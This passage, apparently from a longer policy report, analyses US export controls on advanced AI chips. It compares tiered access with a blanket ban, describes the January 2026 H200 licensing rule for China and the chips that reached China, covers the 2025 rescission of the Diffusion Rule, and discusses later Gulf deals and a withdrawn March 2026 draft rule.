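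One accounting provision worked against the effort to stop diversion. Under both the country cap and national status, BIS would have stopped counting chips that their owner had lost, damaged, moved or resold. This makes sense for limiting the computing power installed in a country, but it also means that a chip that disappears makes room for a replacement. A trusted company would at least have had to report the loss within 30 days, while an ordinary licensee would have had to report it only if its license required it.

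## How does tiered access differ from a blanket ban?

A blanket ban prohibits anyone from selling chips to a named destination, while tiered access allows sales but imposes duties on the buyer. Officials can largely enforce a ban by reviewing shipments, but tiered access requires them to supervise the buyer for as long as the chips are worth stealing. Most of the differences between the two policies follow from this need for continued supervision.

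### The two instruments compared

To enforce a ban, BIS has to find out where a shipment is going and who owns the buyer. Front companies make this difficult, but whether the ban covers a sale is a yes or no question. To run tiered access, BIS also has to know who rents the machines and whether the chips are still there two years later. It has modest resources for this work. According to Mondaq (2026), Congress passed a 2026 spending package with at least $10 million for BIS to enforce the limits on who may use these chips and for what. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia's data center sales were $107.6 billion in a single quarter of that year.

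Under tiered access, BIS can punish a trusted buyer that breaks the rules by withholding future chips. A blanket ban can't threaten buyers this way because they have no legal supply to lose, so it relies on the threat of prosecuting sellers and middlemen. The threat of withholding chips is weaker if the buyer can find another seller, and it doesn't deter a company that plans to cheat once and disappear.

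A ban and tiered access impose costs on different groups. A ban hurts buyers in the banned country and their former American suppliers. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia held about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips and earned 13 percent of its revenue there, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Under tiered access, law-abiding buyers in friendly countries pay for guards and auditors. Companies that operate in several regions may also need duplicate systems, as Alvin Nguyen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*.

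A ban also tempts people to break it, because scarcity raises the price. In November 2026, traders in China were advertising servers with eight of Nvidia's banned B300 chips for about $3 million, compared with roughly $550,000 in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. Nobody has verified the listings, and some of the sellers may be scammers. But even at half the advertised price, a reseller who bought at the American price would have almost $1 million per server for costs and profit. Trusted buyers would have to keep their promises despite offers like that.

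Nguyen thought US controls had strengthened Chinese chipmakers. If Chinese companies can't buy the best American chips, local suppliers get customers they might not have won in open competition. Partner countries have less reason to build their own chips while they can buy plenty of American ones, though tight caps could change that.

| | Ban | Graded access |
|---|---|---|
| What officials must know | The destination and the buyer's owners | The same, plus the buyer's customers and where the chips are later |
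| What they can threaten | Prosecution of sellers and middlemen | Loss of future chips |
| Who bears the cost | Buyers in the banned country and their former suppliers | Mainly buyers in partner countries |
| How it fails | Smuggling and front companies | Approved buyers cheat, or honest ones give up on the process |
| Effect on homegrown chips | Hands the target's chipmakers a captive market | Small, while partners can buy enough |

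### The ban inside the Diffusion Rule

Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS continued to ban chip exports to tier 3 countries, where the Carnegie Endowment saw essentially no change. BIS changed the rules for all other countries, partly to keep that ban effective.

When a ban covers only China, chips still get there through countries such as Malaysia. Washington could have banned sales to Malaysia too, but doing the same for every country through which chips might reach China would have meant giving up much of the foreign market. Selling to Malaysia on conditions was a way to protect the ban on China while giving up fewer sales.

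Conversely, many of the conditions would have had little purpose if no buyers had been banned, since nobody needs to document the custody of a chip that anyone may buy. The percentage limits on American cloud companies are an exception, because officials also wanted to keep frontier training in the United States.

Western governments had combined tiered access with a ban before. From about 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, brought together the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods and needed the others' consent to make exceptions for exports of the most sensitive ones. In the 1980s, the United States offered easier licensing to countries outside the committee, such as Switzerland, if they adopted comparable controls. From 1985, CoCom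 also treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union.

CoCom's best-known failure came from inside the trusted group, when a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. By the time the sales came to light in 1987, the Soviet Union already had the machines. The US Senate then voted to shut Toshiba out of the American market for at least two years, and the company's chairman and president resigned within hours, the Observer recounts.

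CoCom also depended on agreement among governments, each of which licensed its own exporters. BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule on its own authority and claimed jurisdiction over the chips wherever they were made. BIS could therefore act without waiting for allies, but this gave them less of a stake in enforcing the rule.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, the downgraded chip Nvidia designed for China, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

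The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit under both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

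To qualify for the milder review, an exporter has to meet these conditions:

- Supply: no American customer waits longer because of the export, and its production takes no factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
- Volume: the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau stays at or below half of what US customers have received for domestic use since the model went on sale.
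- Use: the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and barred parties get no remote access.
- Cloud customers: the exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other destinations.
- Security: the exporter describes how the buyer screens its customers and physically protects the chips.
- Testing: before each shipment, an independent American laboratory confirms that the chips match the specifications in the application. It may test a sample.

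These are conditions on a buyer, so BIS was now offering graded access to an adversary. In some respects, BIS required less of a Chinese buyer than it would have required under the Diffusion Rule of a validated company in Poland, which would have had to report its chips twice a year and open its records to audits. The January rule sets no fixed schedule for counting chips after delivery, though BIS can attach conditions to a license and promised to check the certifications routinely. The laboratory test measures only how powerful a chip is, so it doesn't help BIS learn who will use it.

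BIS limited the change to exports from the United States. It kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries to China, and for Chinese-owned buyers outside China. On paper, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, therefore had a better chance of getting a license for H200s shipped to Beijing than to Johor, Malaysia.

The requirement to ship from the United States fits the government's plan to collect its share of the sales. Trump had said that 25 percent would go to the United States, but the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so he imposed a tariff on the chips when they enter the country. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip bound for China would presumably enter the United States first and incur the 25 percent tariff there. According to Mondaq's account of the proclamation, the tariff covers two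 narrow performance ranges, which match the H200 and the MI325X, and exempts chips that stay in the country for uses such as American data centers and research. The tariff isn't specific to China. A buyer in a partner country would also face it if its H200s passed through the United States, but could have them shipped directly from Asia.

### The case for selling and the objections

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Raimondo had used a similar phrase a year earlier, but with the word "trusted". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes an interview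 in which he said giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country". He had estimated that China's AI market alone would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

On this view, Chinese developers who buy Nvidia's chips keep using Nvidia's software, and Chinese chipmakers lose the revenue. BIS intended the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States. The volume limit helps, and so does the H200's age, since Nvidia had already released a successor. But the limit applies to each chip model separately, so it doesn't cap China's total supply.

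Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing the day after BIS released the rule that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Witnesses at the hearing also doubted that the conditions could work, because they considered it nearly impossible to stop privately purchased chips from aiding the Chinese military, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. BIS made much the same argument in 2023, when it defended countrywide controls on the grounds that military-civil fusion made harmless buyers hard to identify. In the January rule, BIS returned to screening buyers individually without explaining what had changed.

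The House Select Committee on China (2025) had objected before the rule came out. It told the Commerce Secretary that the existing controls were highly effective and had driven China to "increasingly desperate illicit procurement", and it cited a report that the AI developer DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips. That report only partly supports the committee's claim, because a company that resorts to smuggling is evidently constrained by the ban but still gets some of the chips.

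Some members of Congress wanted to write the dividing line into law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill with a "restricted" tier. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, said this tier would stop sales of Blackwell chips to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Meeks had separately proposed banning the H200 too.

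### What reached China

For months, very few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China. Nvidia had hoped to start shipping before mid-February 2026 and expected initial orders of 40,000 to 80,000 chips. On February 24, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but Khaleej Times reported that they had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

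Beijing held back because officials worried about dependence on American technology and wanted customers for domestic chips. One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. The American tariff apparently added to officials' suspicion. They feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through US territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

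*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that in August China let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under import licenses granted case by case. Washington and Beijing were now both reviewing the trade one application at a time. Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use the H200 for training and to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. According to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, by November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

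Even 10,000 H200s provide substantial computing power. At their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, while the stockpile in Hong Kong could do so in two days.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper chips, including the H200, to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. That seems too low for the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it would be only $4,000 per chip, about a tenth of what a card in an H200 server cost on China's unofficial market a year earlier. Nvidia may have recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or the anonymous estimate may be too high. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these products to China and gave no reason.

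Two days later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the license records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips out of 3.4 million that companies asked to ship, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, and all four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether BIS had seriously reviewed the security risks. The records cover only permissions and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips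 for China* (2026).

The episode complicates the argument that bans drive China to build its own chips. Washington offered to sell, and Beijing rationed the imports to protect its own industry. In October, an H200 server cost about three times as much on the unofficial market as it had a year earlier, so Chinese companies clearly wanted more than they could get. Still, earlier American bans may be why Beijing was so wary of depending on Nvidia, and a new offer to sell may not restore a government's confidence after its supply has been cut off.

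### Do controls on partners still make sense?

One answer is that tiered access and a blanket ban no longer differ, at least for the H200. The main security reason for supervising an H200 in Malaysia is to keep it from China, and BIS has approved 879,000 of these chips for China itself. That is more than 17 times the number that all of India's unvalidated buyers together could have licensed under the Diffusion Rule over three years without government assurances. An Indian official could fairly ask why a partner should accept caps or inspections on a chip that Washington licenses to Tencent.

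The other answer is that BIS has more control over licensed sales than over diverted chips. It knows the licensed buyer's name and can refuse the next order or stop the trade altogether. It can do neither if the same buyer gets its chips through an unsupervised company in Malaysia, and diverted chips may well go to the military users whom the January rule excludes. Beijing's rationing also keeps buying through intermediaries attractive. CNA's sources said small quantities of H200s had reached China this way while the large stock remained in Hong Kong.

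The second answer is stronger for more advanced chips. Washington still bars sales of Blackwell processors to China, so a partner that lets them reach China gives it something it can't buy legally. Light supervision would probably be enough for the H200, mainly to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. If Washington raised the limit for China to include Blackwell, most of the security case for controls on partners would disappear, and the main remaining reason would be to keep frontier training in the United States and allied countries.

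## Would limits on partners push them toward China?

Controls on partners also have drawbacks, which the Trump administration gave as its reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. It did not argue that the tiers would have failed to keep chips from reaching China. Companies had complained about lost business, governments had complained about their rank in the tiers, and critics in Washington had warned that restricted countries would buy from China instead.

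Critics usually made three separate claims together, as though each proved the next: that the tiers insulted allies, that the caps would reduce American companies' sales, and that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. But an offended ally may keep buying American chips because nobody else sells good ones, and an American company can lose a sale without a Chinese company gaining it. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

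### The insult to allies

Poland and Switzerland had a particular grievance because they were dropped from the list of favored partners. A draft of the rule named 20 partners, according to *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), a critique by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The final list kept the other 18. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the software and cloud company Oracle who attacked the rule in several blog posts, asked sarcastically in *America Last* (2025) what the two countries had done in the two weeks between the draft and the final list. He also pointed out that BIS had put Israel in the same tier as Yemen.

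Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went to Warsaw in February 2025 to announce a $700 million data center expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he wrote that the rule had left leaders of partners like Poland asking why they were in the second tier. India and Israel also complained, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside tier 1, and the research firm Rhodium Group objected in *Silent Saboteurs* that this fractured the EU's internal market. A company in Munich could have ordered as many chips as it liked, while one in Vienna would have been limited to what was left of Austria's cap.

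Defenders replied that few countries would notice the limits. When the rule came out, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that it would mainly affect the handful of countries able to build major AI data centers. This answers the commercial complaint better than the diplomatic one. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it that it may not try. Low demand also weakens the defenders' case. If Poland was never going to need 50,000 H100s by 2027, Washington offended an ally for almost no gain in security.

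Some tier 2 countries would have benefited. Buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia already needed licenses and would have gained easier ways to get chips. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates, which had spent months negotiating over G42, to welcome the clarity.

Washington could have undone much of the insult with modest changes to the rule. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the AI developer Anthropic, strongly supported the rule but recommended letting countries with robust data center security and technology controls move up a tier. The Carnegie Endowment proposed adding Israel, Switzerland and the whole EU to the favored group, and telling all other countries that they could move up, which the rule had not mentioned. A longer list would still have left some countries just below the cutoff, and India, with its history of nonalignment,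 would have been hard to place on any list. But these are problems with where BIS drew the lines, and they don't show that a system of tiers can't work.

### Lost sales

Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home (Fortune, 2025), so it had plenty to lose. In a company statement, vice president Ned Finkle said the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would restrict technology already found in gaming PCs. The point about gaming PCs was weak, because for most of the world BIS had exempted chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, a post about the draft rule, Oracle's Glueck (2025) claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent and hand it to China.

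Glueck's figure is hard to reconcile with where the data centers were. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put more than half of the world's AI data center capacity in the United States and more than 75 percent in tier 1. If American companies had lost every customer in tier 2, they would therefore have lost about a quarter of the market at most, and the rule allowed many of those sales. Existing capacity is an imperfect guide to future orders, because some tier 2 countries were growing fast, but to justify his figure they would have had to add several times as much capacity as the United States and all its closest allies combined.

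Malaysia is the critics' best case. CSIS reported that its data center capacity had been 100 megawatts in 2023 and would reach about 3,500 by 2027, with nearly half designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, then 50,000 of them would need:

$$50{,}000 \times 1.4\ \text{kW} = 70\ \text{MW}$$

The chips allowed under Malaysia's basic cap would have used only about 4 percent of the roughly 1,700 megawatts planned for such chips. Companies with validated status could have built beyond the cap, but CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7 percent limit. Glueck was therefore defending that investment as well as a principle.

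Officials wanted to prevent some of the business that critics counted as lost. CSIS expected the Chinese company ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, nearly a fifth of the country's projected capacity. ByteDance would be a large customer for a cloud company, but officials worried about Chinese access to advanced chips would see its lease as a good reason for the cap.

Smith was more worried about Microsoft losing customers' confidence than about it reaching the caps. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. The Polish expansion came to less than 1 percent of that budget, so the 7 percent limit would hardly have constrained it, even allowing for the difference between spending and computing power. But banks and ministries commit to a cloud provider for many years, and Smith wrote that customers in tier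 2 countries now doubted whether Microsoft could sell them the capacity they would need later. A company can lose sales over such doubts even in a country that never comes near its cap.

BIS had also fixed the cap through 2027, even though the market changes every year. CSIS calculated that an allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,200 of the still newer GB300s. The total computing power would be the same, but the buyer would fall behind competitors whose supply kept growing.

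The best reply to the claim about lost sales is that chips were scarce. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that American AI developers could not get enough of them and that demand would probably exceed supply for years. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a cap on exports to Malaysia mostly changes who gets the chips. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, because it needs enormous amounts of computing power and would benefit if more chips stayed in the United States. The reasoning is still sound, at least for chipmakers during a shortage, but it applies less to a cloud company that has already committed money to a site in Malaysia.

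The critics disagreed about the remedy. Glueck wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and consult the industry before writing another. ITIF would have controlled only clusters of 100,000 chips or more, some of which are big enough to spot in satellite images. Microsoft would have kept the security standards for data centers and dropped the caps. The Carnegie Endowment wanted to keep the overall limit on how much computing power trusted companies could put in tier 2, but remove the 7 percent limit for each country, which it thought did little for security. BIS could have adopted several of these changes without giving up the checks on buyers.

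### Who would have supplied the chips instead?

The most serious objection was that the United States would lose customers to China. ITIF argued that if the United States forced countries to pick a side, many would pick China, because only the United States was threatening to cut them off. If BIS capped a friendly country like Singapore at half the chips it could use, a foreign competitor would supply the rest and be well placed to win the next order.

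Critics cited two precedents. Smith compared the situation to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers had risen rapidly a decade earlier. Breaking Defense (2025) mentioned drones, which China arguably sold around the world after the United States restricted its own exports. But in *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told a Senate committee that China had come to dominate drones, telecommunications and solar power without facing comparable American export controls. Either way, both precedents involve goods that Chinese companies could make in large numbers and sell abroad, and officials saw no sign that they could do the same with AI chips.

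The fear that China would "backfill" orders by stepping in as an alternative supplier was prominent in the administration's deliberations for a year, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Officials discounted it because China was itself short of chips. CSIS was very critical of the rule but agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, and put Huawei at least one to two generations behind.

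Both Glueck and ITIF answered that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. They were technically right, and Anthropic acknowledged that Huawei's large integrated systems could nominally match or even exceed Nvidia's. But this approach requires the supplier to make more chips, which Huawei struggled to do. Anthropic cited an estimate that only about 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips came out of the factory without defects, and that this share had not improved in five years.

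Huawei has fallen further behind Nvidia since the rule was written. By the figures in Anthropic's comment, Huawei's Ascend 910C was a little under a third as fast as Nvidia's GB200 in the spring of 2025 and did half as much work per watt. In June 2026 Feith testified that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trailed Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Anthropic and Feith may have measured performance differently, so the exact change is uncertain, but there is no sign in their figures that Huawei was catching up.

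Quantity is the more important constraint. Feith cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The estimate for American production was 6.89 million. The GB300 is built around the B300, so CSIS's conversion gives a rough idea of how many country caps Huawei could have filled:

$$\frac{62{,}000}{13{,}200} \approx 5 \qquad\qquad \frac{160{,}000}{13{,}200} \approx 12$$

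If Huawei had exported everything it made in 2026, leaving nothing for China, it could have supplied five to twelve tier 2 countries with as much computing power as the basic cap allowed them over three years. Feith was arguing for tighter controls, and another analyst might choose higher estimates, but even five times the upper figure would be only about an eighth of American output.

Chinese companies also wanted those chips themselves. Feith noted that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. The high price of H200 servers on China's unofficial market in October 2026 suggests that the shortage persisted.

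Production figures give an upper bound on Huawei's exports but don't show where its chips went. Beijing could still send a few thousand to a government it wanted to win over, and a sale of that size could matter politically even if it were too small to noticeably affect Nvidia's business. US policy could also loosen the limit on supply, because every H200 that reaches a company in China potentially frees a Huawei chip for export.

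Some critics made much longer-term predictions. John Villasenor, in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the UAE would invest in supply chains beyond the reach of American export law and build closer technology ties with China. CSIS expected a group of tier 2 countries to gradually develop a modest AI industry of their own so that they would depend less on Washington. It also thought the rule would make open models more attractive, because BIS had exempted models with published weights, and China released more of these than any other country.

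Huawei's output in 2026 can't confirm or refute a prediction about the 2030s. Still, advanced chips would be very hard to make without American software and tools. Anthropic reported that China was still struggling to produce them despite a projected $76 billion of investment in its semiconductor supply chain over 2025 and 2026, and India or Brazil would be unlikely to do better soon. Open models are a more realistic way to reduce dependence on the United States, since a government can download a Chinese model and run it on Nvidia's chips. American AI developers would lose business, but the government would still need American hardware, so Washington would keep most of its leverage.

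### The decision of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS mainly argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS did not mention the risk that buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

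"Downgrading" was a fair description for Poland and Switzerland, whose companies could previously buy the chips without a license, but less so for the tier 2 countries whose buyers had needed licenses since 2023.

On the same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific models of Huawei's Ascend. The administration was thus making Chinese chips less attractive while removing the caps that were said to push buyers toward them. Two more documents dealt with diversion and the use of American chips to train and run Chinese models. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that the announcements required more diligence from companies.

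BIS promised a replacement but gave no date, and did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, agreed that the rule was too rigid for allies but noted that the administration had offered no clear alternative. Anthropic had warned two weeks earlier that even a pause would encourage Chinese companies to stockpile chips.

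The delay may have opened a gap in the older controls. Feith told senators that the Biden administration had incorporated its restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers abroad into the Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule without formally replacing it, Chinese subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers with Blackwell chips that were off limits to buyers in China. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that such sales needed a license.

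BIS acted before the compliance date, so the tiers were never tested in practice. No exporter had to turn away an order because a country had used up its cap, and no buyer had to choose between meeting Washington's conditions and ordering from Huawei. The observed reactions, such as nervousness among customers in tier 2 countries and the Chinese stockpiling that Anthropic described, came before anyone had to comply with the rule.

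Later purchases can't fill this gap in the evidence, because buyers in most tier 2 countries have been able to order American chips without a cap since May 2025. What they have bought from Huawei since then is little evidence of what they would have done under a cap. The production estimates are more useful because they put an upper bound on what Huawei could have sold, whatever the demand. They suggest that, through at least 2026, most buyers who wanted more chips than their country's cap allowed would have had to accept American conditions or wait. The estimates can't show how many would have accepted, or how much resentment that would have caused among governments whose help Washington needed against smuggling.

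## Who has counted as a trusted partner since May 2025?

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries". But there was no longer a list showing which countries were trusted, so for the next year governments found out how much Washington trusted them mainly by negotiating. In 2026 BIS began naming countries in its regulations again, promoting the United Arab Emirates in July and singling out five other countries as diversion risks in November. It also began to give more weight to whether the company receiving the chips was American.

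### Deals in the Gulf

On May 15, 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, President Trump announced a framework for cooperation on AI in Abu Dhabi. G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Chinese holdings to get Nvidia chips, would build a five-gigawatt data center campus, and American cloud companies would run much of it. The UAE promised to align its security rules more closely with Washington's and to prevent diversion. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those it was getting at home. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) still describes the chip approvals as subject to the UAE's "reaffirmed commitment" to matching investments.

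Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If they were all GB300s, one year's supply would have about 38 times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed a country over three years. The 500,000 figure was preliminary, but it gives an idea of how much computing power the new administration was willing to let one partner import.

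Saudi Arabia made its own arrangements the same week. Nvidia agreed to supply 18,000 GB300s to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and the Saudi firm DataVolt planned to put $20 billion into American data centers and energy. In November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington, the two governments signed an AI partnership. The Commerce Department then authorized Humain and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. By the conversion that CSIS used, this comes to:

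$$35{,}000 \times \frac{50{,}000}{13{,}200} \approx 133{,}000\ \text{H100s}$$

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have let a company with national validated status, the most trusted kind of tier 2 buyer, install up to 100,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2025. Each Gulf company got permission for about a third more than that.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips as long as approved American companies operated the data center and provided the cloud service. On this view, the US government doesn't need to know much about the host country because it trusts the American operator there.

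David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a more commercial argument. He wanted to judge the competition with China by market share, so he counted a Gulf state as a win if it built on American chips and a loss if it built on Huawei's. He also thought people exaggerated the danger of smuggling, since an inspector can visit a data center and count the servers, which are eight feet tall and weigh about two tons. Inspections are a fair answer to worries about a large, well-known campus in Abu Dhabi, but they help less with a small reseller whose data center may not exist, and counting servers doesn't show who is renting them.

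The matching investment is harder to defend as a security measure. Paying for a data center in Texas does not make a chip in Abu Dhabi any safer. The investment does serve another aim of the Biden officials, which was to keep plenty of computing power in the United States. They pursued it by limiting where American companies could put their chips, while the Trump administration asked the foreign buyer to pay for American capacity. This suits a country with a sovereign wealth fund, but Kenya or Peru could promise excellent security and still be unable to offer a comparable investment.

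Negotiated deals also brought back the slow, country-by-country talks that Biden officials had wanted the Diffusion Rule to replace. Bloomberg News reported the first approvals for the UAE in October 2025, five months after the announcement. Those approvals covered American companies' projects, not G42's.

### Exporting the American "stack"

The administration did try to set up a program that more countries could use. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which told the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. The "stack" is everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips, servers and cloud services to data systems, models, security measures and finished applications. Consortia of companies would put together complete packages and name the countries or regions where they wanted to sell them. The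 government would offer diplomatic support and access to federal loans and guarantees for the packages it selected. Commerce started the program in October 2025 by asking industry how the consortia should work.

The order's aim is close to Jake Sullivan's in January 2025, when he wanted the world to build its AI on American technology. But the order created no new right to buy chips. The consortia must still comply with US export controls, so a government that chooses an American package still has to wait for BIS approval if chips sent to its country need a license. The program helps American companies sell to partners, but it doesn't determine which partners Washington trusts.

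The State Department came closer to defining trusted partners in December 2025 with the Pax Silica declaration, a nonbinding statement on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Its first signatories included Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026, and India in February. The department listed building "trusted technology ecosystems" among the goals in its fact sheet, using almost the same phrase Gina Raimondo had used for the Diffusion Rule.

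The Diffusion Rule had placed Israel, Singapore, India, Qatar and the UAE in tier 2, so the declaration gave them a higher standing. The US did this partly because it had to concede little. Signatories received no license exemption or allotment of chips, and BIS kept the power to decide on exports. Signing did little to protect Singapore and Israel in November 2026.

### The draft of March 2026

In March 2026 Bloomberg News and Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a general rule after all. It would have required American approval for nearly all exports of advanced AI chips, to allies as well as everyone else, and the conditions would have become stricter as the order grew:

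- For up to 1,000 GB300s, an exporter would have faced a fairly simple review, with some exemptions.
- For larger clusters, companies would have needed clearance before they applied for a license, and might have had to disclose details of their business and accept site visits.
- For more than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country, the host government would have had to give security assurances and invest in American AI.

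These steps were generous compared with the Diffusion Rule's limits. A thousand GB300s have about as much computing power as 3,800 H100s, more than twice what the rule's exception for small orders would have allowed a buyer in a year. The top step, 200,000 GB300s, was equivalent to about 760,000 H100s, or 15 times the rule's basic cap for a country.

Commerce denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome and overreaching. It said officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had taken in the Middle East. The denial was accurate about the list of countries, since the draft graded orders by size and did not favor a group of allies. Under the draft, a company in Munich would have faced the same steps as one in Kuala Lumpur, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it would have needed only to sign a promise. Otherwise the draft closely resembled the rule.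 Both required licenses worldwide, with lighter treatment for small orders and assurances from governments for large ones, and the draft's main addition was the investment.

The department withdrew the draft later that month. On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule and would focus on new rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status with AI Chip Access Limited* (2026). BIS had already published terms for one country.

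### The UAE moves up

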